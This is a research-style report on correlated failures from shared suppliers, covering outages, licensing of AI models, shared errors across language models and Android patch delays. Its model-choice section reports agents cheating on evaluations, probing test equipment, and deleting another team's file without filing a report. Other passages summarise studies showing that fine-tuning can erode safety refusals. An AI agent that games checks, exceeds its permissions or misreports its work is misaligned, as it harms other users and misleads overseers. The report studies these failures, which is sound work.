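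Complaints to Downdetector are weaker evidence because they show that people had trouble reaching a service, but not whether the fault lay with the AI model, the cloud company running it or the network in between. The September outages are therefore a good reason to investigate whether AI companies share a dangerous component, but not evidence that they do.

### How much time each failure left

Suppliers or investigators explained what had gone wrong with the other four components, so these failures can be compared by how quickly they spread, how much warning there was and how easily the supplier could undo them.

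| Failure | Speed of onset | Warning | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takata inflators | Years of decay, then separate explosions from 2003 onwards | Five years between the first known rupture and the first recall | A new part for each car; over 4.8 million US vehicles still unrepaired in 2026 |
| Ericsson certificate | Minutes | None for O2 or SoftBank, though the expiry date was already in the software | 4 hours 25 minutes at SoftBank; almost 23 hours at O2 |
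| CrowdStrike file | A crash soon after each computer received the file | None for customers, though the mistake was five months old | File withdrawn in 78 minutes; about 99% of machines back within ten days |
| Amazon database | Immediate | None | Under 3 hours for the database; about 14½ hours for most other services |

The inflator failure developed most slowly and has been by far the hardest to reverse, because a mechanic has to replace each inflator, while engineers can change software remotely. Recovery from a software failure can still be slow. CrowdStrike corrected its mistake faster than Amazon did, but its customers waited longer because the crash disabled the connection through which they would have received the correction. Amazon had a milder version of the same problem, as its engineers had to repair some of their internal tools before they could continue. A supplier therefore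 needs a way to deliver repairs that doesn't depend on its product working.

Advance warning helps only people who recognise it. Evidence against Takata's inflators accumulated for years, but it was scattered among companies that each had a plausible explanation for their own few cases. Ericsson's certificate had a known expiry date, but the operators who depended on it could not see it. In both cases the supplier was best placed to act, and its customers would have needed information from it to protect themselves.

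### Failures that did not happen

Famous disasters are a poor sample for judging whether sharing a component is dangerous. Thousands of news reports covered Amazon's outage, but nobody reports the outages that small companies avoided by renting from Amazon instead of running their own servers. Amazon's outage lasted fourteen and a half hours, or 0.17% of a year. A shop whose own server failed for 20 minutes a week would lose about 17 hours a year without appearing in any count of major outages. The shops' separate failures might still do less harm than one large outage, because customers could go elsewhere, but finding out would require counting both kinds of failure.

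CrowdStrike's record has a similar gap. The damage from its July 2024 outage is visible, but the break-ins its software prevented before and afterwards are not. Many of its customers could not have written comparable software, so a fair comparison would include the attacks they would have suffered with weaker protection. It would also include competitors' products, which customers could have bought instead.

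Takata likewise cannot take credit for every life its air bags saved. Nearly all its inflators worked when people needed them, and Kahane estimates that air bags prevent about a quarter of the deaths of belted drivers in head-on crashes. But a car maker that rejected Takata's inflators in 2001 would still have sold cars with air bags, using inflators from another supplier, possibly ones without ammonium nitrate.

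A small firm's realistic choice may be between a large supplier's component, a worse one of its own, and none at all. To measure what small firms gain from a shared component, researchers would need to follow similar firms with and without it and count ordinary failures as carefully as spectacular ones. Microsoft's comparison of break-ins among customers with and without its security defaults comes closest to this, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

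## Which safeguards pass from an AI model to the products built on it

Customers of a company that builds on another firm's AI model may get less protection than people who use the developer's own app. AI developers protect users by training the model to behave in certain ways, running filters on requests and answers, adding safeguards to their own consumer apps, and forbidding some uses in a use policy. A company that builds on the model gets some of these protections automatically and has to build others itself.

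| Layer | Product built on a hosted model | Product built on downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Comes with the model, though fine-tuning can weaken it | Comes with the model, though anyone can train it away |
| Developer's filters | The developer can apply them, because requests pass through its computers or a cloud partner's | Missing unless the licensee runs its own |
| Safeguards in the developer's app | Missing unless the licensee builds its own | Missing unless the licensee builds its own |
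| Use policy | Binds the licensee; the developer can look for violations and cut off access | Binds whoever accepts the licence; the developer usually can't see what they do |

### One developer's election safeguards

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes all four layers as they apply to elections. During training, Anthropic rewards its Claude models for treating different political views with equal depth. Automated classifiers look for signs of misuse, and a team investigates coordinated abuse. The use policy forbids deceptive campaigns, voter fraud and misleading information about voting. Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that tells Claude to be politically neutral in every conversation. It also shows a banner that directs people who ask about registration, polling places or election dates to TurboVote,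 a nonpartisan service.

A company that connects its own product to Claude gets the model's trained behaviour, which is a substantial safeguard. Anthropic tested two models on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, and they responded appropriately 100% and 99.8% of the time. The rates fell to 94% and 90% in longer simulated conversations that imitated influence campaigns. Anthropic says that monitoring and its system prompt reduce the risk further once a model is in use. A company building on Claude writes its own system prompt, so it gets the protection of Anthropic's prompt only if it includes similar instructions.

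The banner doesn't reach licensees either, because the app displays it separately from the model's answer, as Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* notes. Licensees also have to enable web search in their own products. Claude's training data stop at a fixed date, so without search it may not know who is standing for office. With search available, the two models used it for 92% and 95% of test questions about the midterms. A licensee that leaves search off to save money may give voters out-of-date answers.

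A test can therefore reach different results for the same model, depending on how the testers connect to it. *AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) describes an early test in which experts, including election officials, judged half of the answers from leading AI models inaccurate. The testers had used the interfaces that developers offer to other companies, and they acknowledged that the chatbots' websites might give different answers. The results are a reasonable guide to what other companies were building on, though a poor one to what visitors to those websites would have seen. The models of early 2024 are long out of date, but the interfaces and the websites still differ.

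Anthropic's figures on political use of Claude come from Claude.ai, so they leave out licensees' products. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that in one week before the midterms, about 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke the election rules. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day the share about elections or voting passed 5%, and people were much more likely to want help deciding how to vote in obscure contests such as judicial races. A local newspaper's chatbot built on Claude could face the same tenfold rise in election questions but have no banner.

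### The choice of model

Trained behaviour varies so much between models that choosing one is itself a safety decision. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests that includes how often AI agents cheat. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. It cheats if it fools the scoring system or crosses a boundary instead of doing the job properly. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

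Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
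| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Choosing a well-known developer is not enough, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. A company that downloads one of these models gets no filters from the developer, so it depends more on the model's trained behaviour, which is already weaker.

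These rates describe Gray Swan's scenarios, and an agent doing routine office work may have fewer chances to cheat. Rankings can also change with the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, gives rates from 7.8% to 14.1% for five models in cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's two models cheated less than OpenAI's three in those tasks, the reverse of Gray Swan's order for newer models. The institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not just on the model's capability. If so, a licensee inherits the results of training decisions it had no part in.

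A company that licenses a model can use instructions to reduce cheating, but not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 attempts. Forbidding cheating, listing the banned methods and warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and instructions made cheating more common for four models. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test equipment. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so a company that counted passes would have overestimated the models' abilities.

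### How fine-tuning weakens trained safeguards

A licensee can also damage trained behaviour by accident. Qi and colleagues first demonstrated this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 on ordinary sets of questions and helpful answers. Both models had refused nearly all the harmful requests in the test, but after fine-tuning they complied with many more, up to about a third in GPT-3.5 Turbo's case. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

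Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make answers like the training examples more likely. If every example shows the model helping, the process rewards helpfulness and does nothing to preserve refusals. Refusals also seem easy to remove. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A model that no longer begins with a refusal may go on to help.

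Later experiments showed the same weakness. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser and colleagues also found that safety scores after fine-tuning varied surprisingly widely with trivial changes to the procedure. A licensee that fine-tunes a model and gets a good score on a single test may therefore have been lucky.

Training a model on one narrow subject can also damage its behavior on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions. This did not happen when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a class. Few companies would deliberately train a model on bad code, but a company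 that uses its own old records may not know what is in them.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, and newer ones may hold up better. But a developer's safety tests cover the model it released, not the versions that licensees fine-tune. Similarly, Microsoft had certified CrowdStrike's program, but not the faulty update file that later crashed it.

Filters can limit the harm when fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. Suppose trained refusals stop 99% of harmful requests and a filter catches 90% of the rest, so one in 1,000 succeeds. If fine-tuning cuts the refusal rate to 70%, three in 100 succeed with the filter and 30 in 100 without it. The filter catches a smaller share if it tends to miss the same requests as the model. Even so, careless fine-tuning is more dangerous with downloaded weights, because the licensee has to supply the filter. Weaknesses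 can also pass from one model to another through distillation.

### What use policies require

A use policy makes misuse a breach of contract, but it does not make it technically harder. The rules differ between developers, so the same product may be allowed on one model and forbidden on another. Anthropic prohibits deceptive political campaigns but treats writing campaign material as a legitimate use. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid political campaigning and lobbying. Under these terms, a company that drafts emails for candidates could build on Claude but not on GPT.

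Policies can also require a safety practice. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in September 2025, consumer products that give legal, medical or financial advice must have a qualified professional review that advice and must disclose that they use AI. This comes closest to Google's Android licence, which required phone makers to fix security flaws.

Open-weight models often come with use restrictions too. Programmers have long used licences to control how others use their work. Copyleft licences, for example, let others modify a program only if they release the result on the same terms. The JSON licence of 2002 went further by requiring people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". More recent "responsible AI licences" list specific forbidden uses. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) explains that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lets developers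 require users to accept such terms and give contact details before downloading.

Google's terms for its open-weight Gemma models banned generating pornography. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), the terms also required anyone who passed on Gemma, or a model derived from it, to include a copy of the agreement. The restrictions could then follow the model from one company to the next if each company complied. Anthropic and OpenAI can watch for violations and close an account, but Google would have to find out that someone had broken the Gemma terms and then go to court.

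### How restrictions disappear

Restrictive licence terms often disappear as developers adapt a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* examined two million models on Hugging Face and found that when licences change, they tend to become more permissive, even where the original terms may not allow it. Documentation also gets shorter over successive generations of models. The study suggests that market pressure for openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action.

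The losses are greater when a model goes into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models from Hugging Face into more than 136,000 software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They confirmed that each project's code ran the model, then compared the two licences. In 35.5% of the 362,424 links, the project's licence conflicted with the model's. About 85% of these conflicts involved a model with an AI-specific licence inside a project whose own licence imposed almost no conditions. Only 0.4% of projects using models with AI-specific licences kept a licence of that kind.

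The estimated rate of licence conflicts depends on how one reads the licences. Two older methods of checking compatibility give conflict rates of only 1.1% and 3.2%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that those methods were designed for conventional software and do not account for restrictions on use. Under their method, an application must carry the model's terms even if the application's code has a different licence.

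A missing licence also doesn't prove that anyone has misused a model. Many of these projects probably contain only instructions for downloading the model from Hugging Face, where its licence is still shown. The programmer may have meant the permissive licence to cover only the new code. But someone who reads only the project's licence would not learn that some uses of the model are forbidden. Carelessness seems a more likely cause than defiance, since choosing a different licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts. Projects also dropped most terms unrelated to safety, such as bans on commercial use.

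### A buyer that refused the terms

Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of Defense openly refused to accept any restrictions, then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, and that the law did not yet account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that it should be able to use the technology for any lawful purpose. It argued that the law and its own rules already governed these uses, and that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate.

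Federal courts have disagreed about the designations. In August 2026 a court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October (*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, The Next Web, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

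The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Developers of hosted models generally have that ability, and they use it to fix faults and enforce their policies. A buyer that wants to rule out interference could run downloaded weights instead, but the developer could then do little to enforce any restrictions. Few customers other than the government could put this kind of pressure on a supplier.

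### What licensees add voluntarily

There is little evidence that licensees adopt a developer's safety practices when no contract requires it. The licence studies suggest that many programmers overlook even the terms they have accepted, although public code projects include hobbyists' experiments and may not represent established companies. Similarly, few of Microsoft's business cloud accounts used multi-factor login while it was optional.

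Some large licensees add their own protection. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, filters requests and answers by default. It had a commercial reason to do this because business customers worry about embarrassing output, and its agreement with OpenAI may also have required some safeguards. Customers must apply to Microsoft to switch the filters off, so most companies that rent the models this way get protection without having to build it.

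## Whether products built on the same AI model make the same mistakes

If several products use the same AI model, a person the model misjudges may get the same wrong answer from all of them. The strongest real-world evidence is about a simpler kind of AI, hiring algorithms that one supplier built for many employers.

### One supplier's hiring algorithms

A company called pymetrics screened job applicants with 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a small program to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in a role from random players in its database. The program gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. Employers usually rejected the others without considering them further.

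Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Each applicant kept one identity number across employers, so the researchers could see when the same person failed everywhere they applied, which no single employer's records would show.

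The programs turned down 41.8% of applications on average. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If every position had turned people down at the average rate, independently of the others, about 3% would have failed at all four. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% failed at all ten, compared with about one in 6,000 on the same assumption. Some positions were harder to get than others, so Bommasani and colleagues used each position's rejection rate to calculate how many people would fail everywhere by chance. More people failed everywhere than expected by chance, however many positions they had applied for.

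The 4% figure comes from only 522 applicants who applied for exactly ten positions, so it represents about 21 people who failed everywhere. Of all applicants, 84% applied just once. People who found a job had less reason to keep applying, so unlucky applicants could be overrepresented among those who applied ten times.

A simulation avoids this problem. The researchers drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to run their stored game results through 495 of its programs. This worked for 939 of them, and each got a recommendation from at least 52 programs. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also looked only at positions that had attracted some of the same applicants. A person would have to apply for 25 of these to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

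The programs agreed partly because they used the same information. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a person's results for up to 330 days, so someone who played badly once could carry those results to every employer during that time. Some employers shared a program, but very few applicants were assessed by the same program at two companies.

Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. There, the share of applicants who heard from nobody was close to what chance would produce. This suggests that the single supplier caused the difference, but the comparison has two weaknesses. Some of the 108 companies probably used algorithms too, so they do not represent purely human hiring. The experimenters also made the fictional applicants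 equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who judge them separately will agree about some of them.

The researchers had no independent measure of ability, so some of the people who failed everywhere may have been unsuitable for every job they chose.

The supplier's overall figures also hid a problem for Black applicants in some positions. American regulators may investigate a hiring method if it selects one group at less than four fifths of the rate of the most-selected group. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, which passes this test. But the researchers also examined each position separately and found that about 11% failed the test for Black applicants, even though pymetrics tried to remove such differences from every program it built. These positions received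 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

These were small programs, each trained for one purpose on the same kind of data, so the results may not apply to products built on foundation models.

### Early tests of shared foundation models

*Picking on the Same Person* compared how often several models failed the same person with how often that would happen if their failures were independent. The first experiments used models that predicted things like whether a person had a job or health insurance. Some groups of models were trained on the same records, and others on separate samples from the same source. Sharing records usually made failures coincide more, but the models were about equally accurate either way, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would not notice the difference.

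Tests of whether sharing a foundation model leads to shared failures gave mixed results. One test used photographs of celebrities, with one program looking for earrings and another for necklaces. The researchers expected failures to coincide most between programs built on the same foundation model, CLIP, but they coincided most between programs trained only on the celebrity photographs. The researchers suggested that CLIP's much broader training data had kept the programs built on it from picking up quirks of the celebrity collection. If so, sharing a foundation model can make failures less alike than training every program on the same narrow data would.

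Failures also coincided more when developers left the foundation model's weights unchanged and trained only a small final layer than when they fine-tuned all the weights. In a test with text, changing fewer than 0.1% of the weights had about the same effect as changing all of them, so the number of shared weights is a poor predictor of how alike the failures will be. Companies that use a hosted model often change none of its weights, which is closer to training only a final layer. But the experiments did not include products that differ only in their written instructions.

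*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined systems already in use and found that, in several settings, different systems succeeded or failed on the same cases more often than expected by chance. Improving individual models mostly did not change this. Difficult cases were part of the reason. In one comparison, dermatologists' mistakes partly predicted which cases the models would get wrong together. Shared data or components could explain some of the rest, but the study did not establish the cause.

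### Mistakes that rival models have in common

The largest test of whether language models make the same mistakes is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It used answers already collected for two public rankings, from 349 models in one and 71 in the other. For questions that two models both got wrong, it measured how often they chose the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time.

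| | 349 models on the Hugging Face ranking | 71 models on Stanford's HELM ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Actual average agreement | 42.3% | 60% |
| Added if both models have the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added if both have the same basic architecture | 7.6 points | Not measured |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

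Models that shared a developer or architecture made more of the same mistakes, as the component sharing hypothesis predicts. But on the second ranking, accuracy mattered much more than the developer, so two highly accurate models from rival companies could share more wrong answers than two mediocre models from the same company.

Better models can make more similar mistakes and still fail together less often, because they make fewer mistakes overall. Suppose two models fail together on 10% of questions and give the same wrong answer in half of those cases. They then share a wrong answer on 5% of all questions. If two better models fail together on only 3% of questions but give the same wrong answer in 80% of those cases, they share a wrong answer on 2.4% of all questions.

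Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with 20 language models that rated real résumés. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers each chose independently at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all of them used one model, they would interview the same people, and 75% would get none. Using different models therefore greatly reduced the number of applicants rejected by every employer, but left far more than independent decisions would. Some of these applicants may have been a poor fit for the job.

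The simulation also shows why employers might accept similar models. When each employer had only one job to fill, employers as a group hired the best people by using the newest model from each developer. These models' mistakes were more alike than those of randomly selected models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

### How much a second supplier helps

A second opinion is worth less if it tends to be wrong in the same cases as the first. If N answers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth about

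N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent answers. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.679 between copies of the same model that were making yes-or-no forecasts. Ten copies were therefore worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between using one model and using several. It analyzes 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 questions that people can answer only roughly, such as how many piano tuners work in a city. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. By the formula above, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to 1.1 independent answers, while 30 from different models would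 be equivalent to about 1.65.

Sharing a model made errors much more alike, but different models still shared a lot of error. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the average error by 6.6%, yet no mixture did better than the most accurate model in it. Debate did not help much either. Three rounds reduced disagreement within a team by 93% but barely changed the models' shared error. The models were fairly small, so the exact figures may not apply to the best ones.

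In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including several leading ones, 305 multiple-choice questions. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. A majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%, even though at least one model answered almost every question correctly. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time. Instead, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote counted the weakest and strongest models equally, so a smaller group of good models might have done better.

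In this test, models of similar ability gave the most similar answers, regardless of who made them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model. Fortuna and Bertalanič also found no clear sign that models from the same family shared more errors than other models did. Kim and colleagues did find this effect, but they compared many more models and could detect smaller differences.

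*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models estimated the chance of a "yes" answer to 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations are not strong evidence of shared mistakes, because Spiro's way of measuring errors would produce high figures even for unrelated forecasts. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so any forecast between 0 and 1 is too low when the answer is "yes" and too high when it is "no". If half the answers were "yes", two forecasters who each picked a random number between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75.

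All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias. A company that averaged their forecasts would keep most of that bias.

A company that switches developers, or adds a second model as a check, therefore gains less independence than it might expect, though a second supplier is still a useful fallback during an outage. Kim and colleagues found a related problem when one model marks another's answers. The marker marks as correct any wrong answer that it would have given itself, so it overrates models less accurate than itself. Some markers especially overrated models from their own developer. CrowdStrike's checks had a similar weakness, since several relied on the same mistaken assumption.

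Distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) may reduce independence further. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, found that groups of models distilled from the same teacher model had more weaknesses in common than the models they came from.

### What can be mistaken for a shared error

Some questions are hard for every model, so unrelated models can miss the same ones and look connected, as separately written programs did in Eckhardt and Lee's analysis. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of how much models agree beyond chance can change drastically depending on the assumptions about question difficulty and the choice of models and questions.

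Whether to remove the effect of difficulty depends on what the measurement is for. A hospital that wants to know how often two diagnostic tools will miss the same disease should leave it in, because a missed disease harms the patient whatever the cause. If the hospital is deciding whether to replace one of the tools, it needs to remove the effect, because a disease that is hard for every model to detect will probably be hard for the replacement too.

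Faulty answer keys can also make models seem to share mistakes, because every model that gives the right answer is marked wrong in the same way. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possibly having a wrong official answer, but removing them changed the models' average error on each question by only about 5%. Manrique and colleagues looked at the ten questions that the fewest models got right. Two asked about a document the models had not been given, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Flaws like these affect only a few questions, so they can't explain most of the agreement in either study.

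Models can also be biased toward a particular answer letter. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) reports that the small model Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" in 81% of its replies. If two models chose answers without regard to the question, each answering "A" that often and spreading the rest evenly over "B", "C" and "D", they would agree about 75% of the time when both were wrong, although neither had learned any false fact.

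To find out how much models' preferences for certain answer letters matter, Ali gave 24 models 500 questions, asking each question four times with the correct answer at a different letter. Ali looked for groups of questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what their overall ability would explain. The largest such pattern followed the letter of the correct answer rather than the content of the question. Little of the pattern remained when Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in all four positions. The remainder came mainly from two pairs of near-duplicate models, one of which was Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and possibly from Llama-3.2-1B.

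Testers can even create a pattern by accident. A language model picks its words partly at random, and Ali found that using the same random numbers for every question in a run made the model get unrelated questions right or wrong together. Ali's findings don't disprove the agreement that Kim and colleagues found, because Ali did not measure how often models chose the same wrong answer. But Kim and colleagues did not shuffle the answer options, so models' preferences for certain letters may explain some of that agreement.

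Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and corrected for wrong answers that models in general tend to choose. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two models would choose the same wrong answer to a question, then measured how much more often the pair did so. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Even quite different models therefore chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance, though not by much.

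Tieman and Markou judged how similar models were from their writing on unrelated topics. They compressed two models' writing together into one file, like a zip file. The smaller this file was compared with the two compressed separately, the more patterns the models shared. Pairs that shared fewer patterns tended to make fewer of the same mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy and for how similar their writing was in meaning. The relationship was weak, so the method might help a company shortlist a second model, but the company would still need to test both models on its own work.

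### Studies of real products

None of these studies compares products known to share a foundation model with similar products built on different ones. Most tested models directly, usually with the same instructions and no outside information. Real products add their own instructions and documents, and sometimes a person who checks the results.

These additions could make products' mistakes differ more. Manrique and colleagues did not let the models search the internet, and one of the hardest questions concerned a court ruling issued after the models were trained. A legal product with up-to-date search might answer it correctly while another product built on the same model did not. Instructions also have some effect. Some of the models Fortuna and Bertalanič tested had received two versions of the instructions, and differences between runs accounted for up to 11% of the variation in their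 errors. Most of the error still depended on the question. Products may also share components other than the model, such as a search service, which could make their mistakes more alike.

A convincing study would follow products that do the same job and record which version of which model each one used. It would also need to record the right answer in each case and how much harm a wrong one did, because test scores give a trivial mistake the same weight as a dangerous one. Comparing products that use the same model with products that use different models of similar accuracy would show how much sharing a model affects how often products make the same mistakes.

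Model updates offer a natural experiment because many products change at about the same time when a developer replaces a hosted model. If those products start making the same new mistakes, while similar products on other models do not, the shared model is the likely cause.

Researchers would need records from several companies to test whether products built on the same AI model make the same mistakes. The hiring study was possible because pymetrics agreed to provide its data and had no power to veto the results. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other suppliers from sharing data on the same terms.

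## How repairs, updates and withdrawals reach licensees

If products built on the same AI model share a mistake, the developer may be able to correct all of them at once. A supplier has to work out the repair for a shared component only once, but how fast it reaches licensees depends on the form of licence. A phone maker has to add a chip maker's fix to each phone model separately. The operator of a hosted service can change every customer's product within a day, whether the change fixes a fault or introduces one.

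### From chip maker to phone owner

Four companies make about 99% of the chipsets in Android phones. A chipset is the group of processors that runs a phone's apps, graphics and radio connections. For *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (2024), Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy collected records of 3,676 security flaws in these chipsets. The median flaw affected 277 phone models for Qualcomm chipsets and 652 for MediaTek chipsets. Chip makers reuse code, so the same flaw often appears in several generations of chips.

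A chip maker usually can't send a repair straight to the phones. A fix for a modem, the part that connects a phone to the mobile network, goes through four steps:

1. The chip maker writes the fix, gives it to phone makers and publishes a notice about the flaw.
2. Each phone maker works out which of its models contain the chip, adds the fix to its own version of Android and tests the result.
3. If the phone carries a network operator's brand, the operator has to approve the update.
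4. The owner installs it.

The second and third steps take a lot of work. *50 Shades of Support* (Acar, Tuncay and colleagues, 2024) calculated that Samsung would need about 20,000 variants of each update to cover every combination of model, country and operator.

Repairs used to be rarer. *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) followed 20,400 devices, which received an average of 1.26 updates a year each. Between 2011 and 2015, about 88% of the devices whose status was clear had at least one of 11 known critical flaws at any given time. The paper concluded that the phone makers were the main bottleneck, not Google, the operators or the users.

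More recent studies have measured different stages in the delivery of repairs. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) followed repairs made to Linux, the free operating system whose core Android uses, until they reached Google's Pixel phones.

| Source | What it measured | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Acar and colleagues | Release of Android security updates, for phones with monthly, quarterly and twice-yearly support | About 24, 41 and 63 days |
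| Klischies and colleagues | From the chip maker's notice to an update for an affected phone | Median 71 days; over 266 days for the slowest 5% |
| Shehada and Qian | From a public Linux fix to Pixel phones | Median 181 days |

The last figure comes from only eight cases and excludes repairs that had not arrived by the end of the study. It is still striking because Google makes both Android and the Pixel, so it does not have to wait for another phone maker.

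These delays are dangerous because attackers can learn where to look from the chip maker's public notice while most phones still lack the repair. Phone makers also finish at different times, with a median of 182 days between the first and last phone model to receive the same fix. An attacker can study a repaired phone to learn how to break into the others. Shehada and Qian found that AI agents can turn a public fix into a working attack in hours.

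Repairs to Google's Chrome browser pass through a much shorter chain. According to research that Klischies and colleagues cite, 96% of Chrome's flaws have a repair on the day they become public. Google both writes and delivers the repairs, and it doesn't have to test them on hundreds of phone models.

Some phones may never get a repair. Klischies and colleagues searched phone makers' update notes for chipset flaws and did not find about 41% of those they expected. Phone makers may have repaired some of these without mentioning it, but owners cannot tell. Maar (2025) found that manufacturers often fixed flaws in drivers, the programs that let Android use a phone's hardware, by selling a new model instead of updating the old one.

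Popular phones get security updates sooner. Microsoft looked at the 100 phone models most common among customers of its device-management service and found that most had updates available in the month Google published its list of flaws or the month after.

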